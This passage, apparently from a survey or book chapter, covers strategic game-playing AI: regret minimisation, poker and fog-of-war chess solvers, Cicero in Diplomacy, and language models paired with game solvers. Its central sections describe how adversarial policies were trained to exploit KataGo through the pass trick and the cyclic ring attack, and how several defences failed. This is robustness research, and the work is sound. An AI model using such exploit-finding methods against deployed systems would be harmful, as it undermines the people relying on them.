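Programs find the right frequencies by playing against themselves and recording each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy they used. Under regret matching, the program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignores actions whose total is negative.

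Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), minimises regret separately for every situation a player can distinguish. It weights each outcome by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead there, leaving out the player's own choices.

Take the responder with a queen, facing a bet. Suppose both players start by choosing each option half the time. The deals "jack against queen" and "king against queen" each have a probability of 1/6, and the opener bets in half of them, so each has a weight of 1/12. One CFR update goes as follows:

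value of calling = 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0

value of folding = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6

value of the current half-and-half strategy = −1/12

regret for calling = 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12

regret for folding = −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12

Only calling has positive regret, so in the next round the responder always calls. Suppose the opener now stops bluffing and bets every king. Calling is worth −1/3 and folding −1/6, so the regret for folding rises by 1/6 and the regret for calling stays the same. Both totals are now 1/12, so the responder goes back to calling half the time.

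The strategy keeps swinging, but its average over many rounds settles. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium as their average regret falls towards zero. At equilibrium, the responder calls with a queen a third of the time.

### Solving part of the game during play

No-limit Texas hold'em is far too large to solve in full detail beforehand, so strong poker programs do more of the calculation during the game. This is harder in poker than in chess because the best action with one hand depends on what the player would do with other hands. A chess program can analyse a position without considering how else the game might have gone.

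A solver that treats the opponent's habits as fixed can return a strategy that the opponent can exploit. In the three-card game, suppose the responder's program assumes that the opener bets every king and a third of its jacks. If the responder has a queen, a bet then means a king three times in four, and calling and folding both lose one chip on average. Since the two are equally good under that assumption, the solver might return "always fold". The opener can then profit by bluffing with every jack.

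Safe subgame solving prevents this by adding an option for the opponent to the calculation. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take an alternative payoff, equal to what it would expect against the program's overall strategy. The solver looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than the alternative payoff for any hand. For an opener with a jack, the alternative payoff is −1. If the program always folded the queen, that opener would lose only half a chip on average by playing on, so the solver rejects that strategy.

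Moravčík and colleagues (2017) built DeepStack, which solves a new subgame at every decision. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond that point. It beat professional poker players over about 44,000 hands.

Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm (2018), beat four leading poker specialists over 120,000 hands without using a neural network. It started from a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, and solved the later betting rounds in more detail as it reached them. If an opponent bet an amount missing from the blueprint, Libratus solved a new subgame that included it. Overnight, it added to the blueprint bet sizes that its opponents had used to look for gaps. Its success against people who were probing for weaknesses is good evidence that a purely symbolic system can reason strategically.

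### Obscuro and fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Poker-style solvers have to account for what each player knows about the other's knowledge, and so on without end. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that this involves at most about 1.6 million possibilities in two-player hold'em, but can involve 10¹⁸ in fog-of-war chess.

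The program Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and randomly samples at most a few hundred of them. It builds a subgame from the sample and its earlier calculations, then computes an approximate equilibrium with a variant of CFR. It extends the subgame's tree, mainly along lines that this equilibrium makes likely, and rates the new positions with the neural network from Stockfish 14. It keeps recomputing the equilibrium and extending the tree until its time runs out.

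Obscuro keeps the subgame small by dropping any position when it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. Zhang and Sandholm concede that this isn't always game-theoretically sound, because a dropped position could still affect the right decision. Also, the usual guarantee for CFR applies to average strategies, but Obscuro uses the most recent strategy.

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's record |
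|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834 wins, 33 draws, 133 losses (85.1%) |
| People of varying skill | 100 | 97 wins, 3 losses |
| Top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 wins, 4 losses |

Obscuro played 117 games against people of varying skill, of which 17 were excluded for reasons such as disconnections and deliberate losses, leaving 100. Both the neural network and the search contributed to its strength. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced the Stockfish network in Obscuro with a simple hand-written evaluation, the full program scored 81.9% against the weakened version, which still scored 55.0% against the previous best program.

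Obscuro limits its own randomness. It chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when it calculates that doing so is safe. In another test, it scored 70.2% against a version without these limits. The limits make Obscuro stronger on average, but they could also make it more predictable to someone who studies it. The top human player was able to analyse the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten, but twenty games give even an expert little chance to find and exploit a weakness.

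### A superhuman player without search

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, expand their territory and try to capture the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of about 15 million parameters entirely by self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They describe no search during play. Each turn, the network uses the visible board and a record of earlier observations to assign probabilities to the possible moves, which takes about 32 milliseconds on a laptop. The main symbolic component is a filter that removes illegal moves.

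The agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a rule-based program with elaborate planning algorithms. Superhuman play therefore does not require search in at least this one game with hidden information. The best human still won about a quarter of their games against the agent, so "superhuman" here means better on average, and the agent is far from unbeatable.

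The deployed network uses a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand training steps, which resembles the averaging in CFR. From early in training, this network was about 65 Elo points stronger on average than the one with the latest weights. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains ways of handling opponents that no longer appear in self-play.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

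In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, but only on average, so the player can still lose individual games. Zhang and Sandholm point out that in fog-of-war chess, even a player using an exact equilibrium strategy should sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random.

If the strategy is only an approximate equilibrium, the guaranteed average falls by the strategy's exploitability. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as fog-of-war chess, so researchers have to rely on match results instead.

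With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even for an exact equilibrium, because opponents can work together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and each player then breaks even on average. But if two players agree to always choose heads, a third who keeps playing the equilibrium strategy differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip a round.

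Even without collusion, players may follow different equilibria. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at an intersection. In one equilibrium the first and third cars go while the second waits, and in another only the second car goes. If the first and third drivers follow the first equilibrium and the second driver follows the other, all three cars enter the intersection and crash, with payoffs of −1,000, −1,000 and −100, even though each driver followed an equilibrium strategy.

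### Cicero and Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has both difficulties. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiate in private before each turn, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They don't have to keep their promises. A player who refuses to cooperate usually does badly, so a program needs to predict how people will behave as well as calculate the best moves.

Meta's FAIR Diplomacy Team (2022) described its program Cicero in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. Cicero first predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations, using a model trained on human games. A planner then improves on these predictions, balancing the value of a move against how likely a person would be to make it:

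new probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the predicted probability that a human would choose move a, Q(a) is the move's expected value given what the other players are likely to do, and a larger λ keeps the plan closer to human habits. Suppose people hold their position 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that holding is worth 0.2 and attacking 0.5. The planner attacks about 13% of the time with λ = 1 and about 69% of the time with λ = 0.1.

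From this plan, Cicero selects its own intended moves and the moves it wants the other player to make. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which does not choose the moves, writes a message to fit those intentions. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would probably damage Cicero's position.

Cicero's planner was partly a defence against manipulation. The team warned that a program trained only to imitate people might give up territory when an opponent thanked it for an agreement it had never made, because in human games such messages usually refer to real agreements. The planner also accounts for what each player stands to gain, but it starts from predictions based partly on the conversation, so a convincing lie could still affect the plan.

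Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to one. The result is strong evidence that Cicero could negotiate and plan well among ordinary players, but little evidence of how it would fare against players who knew how it worked and coordinated against it.

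## Can a superhuman player built from a network and search still be exploited?

Unlike Cicero, the Go program KataGo has faced opponents trained to find its weaknesses. David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and it works much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it loses to beginners.

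KataGo looked like a hard target. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Even without search, KataGo's network plays at about the level of a weak professional. The team estimated that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits (search simulations) per move, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 Elo points above the best human player's.

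### How the adversary learned

In the threat model, the attacker plays one side of an ordinary game. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but cannot see or change its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access. KataGo's weights stay fixed, so it does not learn from its losses. The earlier attack, which added two meaningless stones to the board, assumed a more powerful attacker. Wang and colleagues object to that assumption because an attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves might as well make the opponent resign.

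The adversary trained much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search also differed, drawing KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network.

Suppose a move loses to one correct reply and wins against all others, and KataGo's network gives the correct reply a probability of 1%. A normal search assumes the opponent will play well, so it rejects the move once it finds that reply. A search that samples the opponent's replies from KataGo's network will find that the move wins 99% of the time.

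The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the final version of KataGo, so it first trained against early, weak versions. It moved on to a stronger version when it was winning more than half its games. Later in training it faced the final version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

A better Go player would also beat KataGo, so the adversary's wins alone don't reveal a weakness. The team therefore looked for non-transitive play, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another. They found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go novice, won games against the adversary. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

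### A hand-written rule against the first attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules used for computer Go, the game ends when both players pass, and a player gets no points for an empty area that also touches enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones in areas KataGo dominated. KataGo passed without capturing those stones, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for those areas.

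KataGo lost under the computer rules it had trained with, and the team had switched off its optional human-style features. This is evidence against some people's suggestion that KataGo was just following human custom, in which players agree to remove hopeless stones before counting.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, each time after its network had put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The adversary could not beat KataGo once KataGo used a small amount of search, 32 visits per move.

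The team then added a rule for KataGo without search. KataGo may not pass while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory, which is roughly territory the opponent could not take even if KataGo never moved again. An exact algorithm from 1976 identifies the secure groups of stones. After the network and any search have finished, the program sets the probability of passing to zero if the rule forbids it, so the symbolic part can overrule the network.

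The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the repaired program. The repair weakened the program only slightly. The new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The rule also introduced a weakness. In a standoff called a *seki*, whoever plays first in the contested area loses stones there, so the best move may be to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The repaired version had to play into the seki, which loses by 25.5 points. The team discovered this when another adversary, trained against the repaired version, kept setting up seki positions. That adversary lost to the original. The repaired version applied its rule correctly in those games, but the rule left out a case in which passing early is right.

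Wu had already used symbolic code to fix other faults. Go networks often misread ladders, long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo has a separate routine that works out ladders and feeds the result to the network. Wang and colleagues point out that such fixes don't help with flaws nobody knows about.

### The cyclic attack

Retraining against the repaired program produced a different attack. In Go, connected stones of one colour live or die together, and a player captures a group by filling its last adjacent empty point, or liberty. The attack goes as follows:

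1. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring, and with it the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In the game that the team's Go expert analysed in detail, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

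The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move of its own.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the adversary at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. That test had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate at that setting could be anywhere from just under 60% to the mid-80s.

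The falling win rate also doesn't cleanly measure how much search helps KataGo, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network alone, and those predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The team therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and ran longer searches from there. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

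Those games were against an older adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps: in its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the older games. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

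### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022, starting about 0.08% of its practice games from hand-picked positions with rings. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary could no longer beat the new network when the network used a moderate amount of search. The team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

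Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, extended the attacks to networks from December 2023 and May 2024 and tested two defences of their own. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison. Its last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
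|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

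The corresponding percentage for the original KataGo is 10%. Wang and colleagues first put it at 14%, and the newer figure is lower because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo itself.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new "gift" attack on the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses the delay to revive a dead group. The adversary was trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it was less effective against deeper search. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that the repetition rule forbids, but it still made this mistake. The network can fail to use an exact fact it receives as input, whereas the passing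 rule could override the network's choice of move.

For their second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and could generally still beat the earlier ones.

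The ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary without using any of the intermediate defenders, as a real attacker might. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original version beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

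The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer, so it might have trouble recognising a ring that spans much of the board. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which any point can draw directly on information from any other. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

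The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. It does not show that transformers can be attacked with little computation, because the attacker's total training used 4.67 times as much as the transformer's. Most of that went into the original adversary, and the further training alone used less than the transformer's training.

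### Other programs, people and another game

Timbers and colleagues tried a similar attack on a proprietary replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary also used the target's network to predict its moves and faced increasing amounts of search. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica had never played KataGo or a person, so Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength indirectly, as between the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about clearly superhuman play, but it did find a weakness in a different program.

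The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough to make a human professional nearly certain to beat anyone. He later beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits. An attacker can therefore develop a strategy on an open program and use it against a closed one.

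*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) also offers some evidence, from a card game. It reports that agents that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. It attributes the difference to search, even though that search has no game-theoretic guarantee. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test used only one training run per defence.

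### Why KataGo misses the trap

One explanation is that self-play rarely produces these positions. Rings are uncommon in normal Go, and a program that plays only itself has no opponent that would build one on purpose. Unlike CFR, KataGo's form of self-play is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because they had ruled out convolution and because many separately built Go programs share the weakness. They inferred this by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play to test it.

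Another explanation is that the network has never learned the right concept. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties around the ring without detecting when that information returns to its starting point, and so counts the same liberties again. For instance, it might count nine liberties for a ring that has three, and treat the ring as safe.

The team found some support for this in the network's internal signals. They compared positions containing a ring with copies in which changing one or two stones had broken it. The status of the groups and the best move stayed the same, but a few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently. Retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. This links the error to rings, although Wang and colleagues caution that the fault may begin elsewhere in the network.

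The later defences also suggest that KataGo did not learn a general concept. Successive adversaries changed the size and location of the ring, or the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training on one did not reliably protect KataGo from the next.

KataGo can fail to follow a simple winning strategy, as one hand-made position shows. Black has several disconnected groups and can always win by connecting two groups whenever White plays between them, and connecting any two otherwise. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. A few lines of code implementing this rule would have won every game, but someone would first have to notice that the rule was needed.

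The remaining explanation is that the search overlooks the line that reveals the trap, much as it missed the winning move in Nim. One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments, suggested that the network's estimates might be so low that the search needs an enormous number of visits to find the trap. This is consistent with the five positions that a billion visits failed to solve. All three explanations could be true together, with self-play leaving a gap in the network's knowledge that the search fails to make up for.

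They also help explain why retraining works slowly. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that his retrained network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. It would need more rounds of training for the improvement to spread back to earlier positions, where KataGo still has time to escape. Until then, an attacker can win by making the capture inevitable more than a few moves ahead.

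### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

A defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs:

training-compute robustness = the least computation that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games

The adversary may use no more computation per move than the program it attacks. The least computation needed to train an adversary that wins half its games can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half. Experiments give only an upper limit on this minimum, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

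An early version of the cyclic adversary won 64.6% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days. The adversary that won 75% against the May 2024 network used about 3,670 GPU-days in total, roughly five times as many, and the one that won 59% after nine rounds used about 7,340, roughly ten times as many. A better method might have needed fewer.

Adversaries also progressed more slowly against the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary had won 94% against the repaired KataGo after about 1,200 GPU-days. The researchers consider it plausible that much more retraining could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute.

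Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Faster ways of finding attacks could therefore give defenders more attacks to train on, but attackers could use them too. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program update itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The second approach would drop the assumption that the target stays frozen.

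The computation needed to train an attacker protects a program less once someone has found an attack, because people can learn it from game records. Pelrine also reproduced attacks on the defended programs by hand. The researchers therefore use a second standard, human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and consistently get a much better result. Every defended program failed, because an amateur facing the ring attacks could capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring itself.

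The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions. In February 2024, Wu had added positions from two of the newer attacks to KataGo's training, but the next adversary still beat it in most games.

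## Do language models play better with a game solver behind them?

KataGo needed a great deal of training to play only Go, whereas a language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing at once. Researchers have therefore connected language models to game solvers and search, hoping to add strategic skill without training a new network for every game. On average, these hybrids beat similar models playing alone. However, the strongest recent models already play small card games about as well as a solver, so a solver has less to add there. Few of the studies measured how much an opponent could win by looking for weaknesses.

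### How well unaided models play

Famous games are a poor test of strategic reasoning, because a model may have read their solutions during training. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new games. Its program randomly assembles two-player betting games from parts such as the deck, the hand sizes, the betting rounds, auctions, and chances to peek at an opponent's card. It rejects games that run too long, favour one seat too heavily or contain rules that almost never apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the team picked 50 that differed widely from one another. In one of them, each player starts with three cards from an eight-card deck and may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand's score is the sum of its card ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

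Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches against each other. Each pair played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither model benefited from better cards. Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier matches, so they could not learn how an opponent tended to play.

The team solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly and one to within a negligible error. Most of the others were too large to solve on one machine. Ten models then played the solved games against the equilibrium. For 24 of these games, the team also scored the models' tournament decisions by regret, which is the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best available action, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal.

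| Measure | Frontier models | Three weakest models |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per deal against the equilibrium | −0.004 chips | −0.88 chips |
| Zero-regret actions, easiest third of games | 98% | 89% |
| Zero-regret actions, hardest third of games | 93% | 69% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action 99.1% of the time, and at least 98.6% of the time at every level of difficulty. Most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games. The evidence on the hardest games is thin, because the team could score only two of the 16.

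A player who chooses only zero-regret actions can still be exploited. In the three-card poker game described earlier, a responder who folded every queen would get a perfect score, even though an opponent could take advantage of that habit. Breaking even against the equilibrium is also weak evidence that a player is safe, since the rock-heavy player breaks even against uniform play.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested for this by giving each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium randomises. No model mixed its actions as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these decisions. Assuming that the model played every other move at equilibrium, they calculated that the best possible opponent could use this predictability to gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest.

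These amounts are small, and they come from a calculated best response, which is stronger than any trained adversary. But the calculation leaves out the models' mistakes at other decisions and the games nobody could solve. The regret scores also cover only positions that arose in ordinary matches. KataGo's blind spot was in positions that ordinary opponents rarely created, and the study did not train an opponent to look for such positions.

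One of the generated games shows how a habit can win in a tournament and still be exploitable. The rules reveal who holds the queen, so the player with the queen knows that any bet comes from a jack or a king. At equilibrium, the other player bets every king and bluffs with 9 out of 13 jacks. Almost nobody bluffed in the tournament, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding its queens. An opponent who knew this could have exploited it by bluffing with every jack. GPT-6 Astra did bluff, including against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with every queen, and Astra lost six chips on each of those bluffs.

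Another experiment tested how well language models exploit fixed strategies. Three models wrote strategy programs for 20 of the games, and other models played against them, sometimes with the program's strategy in the prompt. On five solved games, each player's score ranged from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the strategy and 0.81 when it could not, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. An off-the-shelf model can therefore exploit a simple fixed strategy almost fully once the strategy's code leaks, which supports the advice to assume that an adversary knows the design.

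Unaided language models still have trouble with full-size poker. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of no-limit Texas hold'em from the poker company GTO Wizard. The strongest model tested, a version of GPT-5.3, lost about 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands to a near-equilibrium strategy. That model is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

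### Writing the game down for a solver

A model that plays a game badly may still be able to describe it to a program that plays it well. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) introduces GameInterpreter for this purpose. It turns a description in ordinary language into a game tree, which lists every possible sequence of moves and what each player receives at the end.

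Hidden information is the difficult part. The tree has to record which positions a player cannot tell apart, such as facing a bet from a jack and facing the same bet from a king. When the researchers simply showed a model examples and asked for the whole tree, it often got this wrong. GameInterpreter divides the work:

1. The model identifies the positions that a player cannot distinguish and writes code that groups them.
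2. Using that result, the model writes code for the complete tree.
3. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. Gambit, a standard program for analysing games, can then compute Nash equilibria from the finished tree.

The researchers tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With the best of them, the system correctly translated all 18 games in a new test set, which included Kuhn poker and versions of other classic games. It also correctly translated every game in an older set, mostly small games in which both players move at once. The older set describes the same underlying game in many different ways, so the result is good evidence that ordinary changes of wording do little harm, though nobody wrote the descriptions to mislead the model.

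The study tested whether the trees were correct but did not have the system play against anyone. Correct trees matter because the solver's guarantee applies only to the game it receives. Suppose the model writes down a bet of two chips instead of one in the three-card game. The code runs and Gambit reports no error, but the responder's only equilibrium strategy with a queen in the two-chip game is to fold every time, which is exploitable in the real game. Logical formalisation has the same weakness.

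Game size is another limit. Writing out the full game tree works for Kuhn poker, but 23 of the 50 GENSTRAT games remained unsolved even though their exact rules were available as code.

### Refining a strategy through simulated play

A solver can also improve the model's own strategies. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which a language model proposes strategies, a program simulates or solves games among them, and the model then looks for good replies. They used Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023.

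Their main example is Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields. Whoever wins more battlefields scores 1, and the other scores −1. The team first asked the model for an allocation many times and treated the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy. This strategy was close to random, with a slight preference for bad allocations. The two most common allocations each left two battlefields empty, which made winning impossible. Asking the model to reason about its opponent before answering helped a little but did not produce consistently strong strategies.

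The researchers then compared three versions of the loop. In the simplest, the model replies to the strategy from the previous round. In the second, it replies to an equal mix of the strategies from all earlier rounds. The third computes a Nash equilibrium among the strategies found so far, prompts the model for replies to it, adds the most common reply to the collection and recomputes the equilibrium.

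The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in three games. In the tennis coach game, two coaches each choose the order in which their four players compete. In the all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The games have different payoffs, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| What the model replies to | Colonel Blotto | Tennis coach | All-pay auction |
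|---|---|---|---|
| The previous round | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A mix of all earlier rounds | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| The equilibrium among strategies so far | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.059 |

Replying to the previous round produced the highest payoffs in some rounds of Colonel Blotto, but it was also the easiest version to exploit. An exploitability of 1 means that the best opponent wins every game. The model cycled through three strategies, each of which beat the one before it and lost to the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

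Kempinski and colleagues found that the unaided model had fairly low exploitability because it played almost at random, which gave an opponent little to predict. But it was still weak, and in Colonel Blotto the loops matched or beat it in every round. A designer who looked only at average payoff might have chosen the most exploitable version. The researchers could detect this without training an adversary because the games are small enough to calculate the best possible opponent.

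The team also proved that a simplified version of the equilibrium loop eventually reaches a true Nash equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible strategy. The loop keeps adding strategies until it has them all, and the solver then has the complete game. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes. The condition can also fail in practice, because many systems discard a model's least likely words before choosing among the rest. The solver can't consider a strategy that the model never suggests, much as AlphaZero's search can overlook a move with a very low prior.

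### Putting a solver's rules in the prompt

Strong poker solvers already exist, and the difficulty is getting a language model to use what they calculate. Human writing about poker is a poor substitute for solver output because it tends to explain one memorable decision at a time, while an equilibrium specifies how often to take each action with every possible hand. In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an open model on text from a poker forum. The model learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but it did not reliably learn to balance its play across hands.

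They instead drew on more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver. From these they built a decision tree that sorts situations by features such as the betting so far, the shared cards and the estimated value of each action. Each leaf of the tree names a single action, and the tree produces a mixed strategy by dividing probability among the leaves:

probability of action a = sum of the probabilities of reaching each leaf labelled a

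If a hand has a 50% chance of reaching one "bet" leaf, 20% of reaching another and 30% of reaching a "check" leaf, the tree's output is to bet 70% of the time. The method also finds similar hands that the solver plays differently in the same situation, and identifies the feature that separates them. The resulting rules go into the language model's prompt, and its weights don't change.

Across eight model configurations, the average distance between the model's action probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. The model's most likely action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%.

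Distance from the solver's strategy doesn't measure wins or exploitability. In the three-card game, a responder who calls with a queen 23% of the time is close to the equilibrium rate of 33%, but an opponent who noticed the gap could bluff with every jack and lose an average of 0.85 chips per jack instead of one. Small errors do the most harm when they all lean the same way, because one counter-strategy then exploits all of them.

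The experiment also gives the model a lot of help. It hides the solver's answer for the hand being tested, but it uses that hand's solver data to choose which rules and comparisons the model sees. This is reasonable for producing explanations that people and models can follow, but it is of little use for resisting an opponent, since anyone running the solver during a game could play its answer directly.

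### Letting the model guide a search

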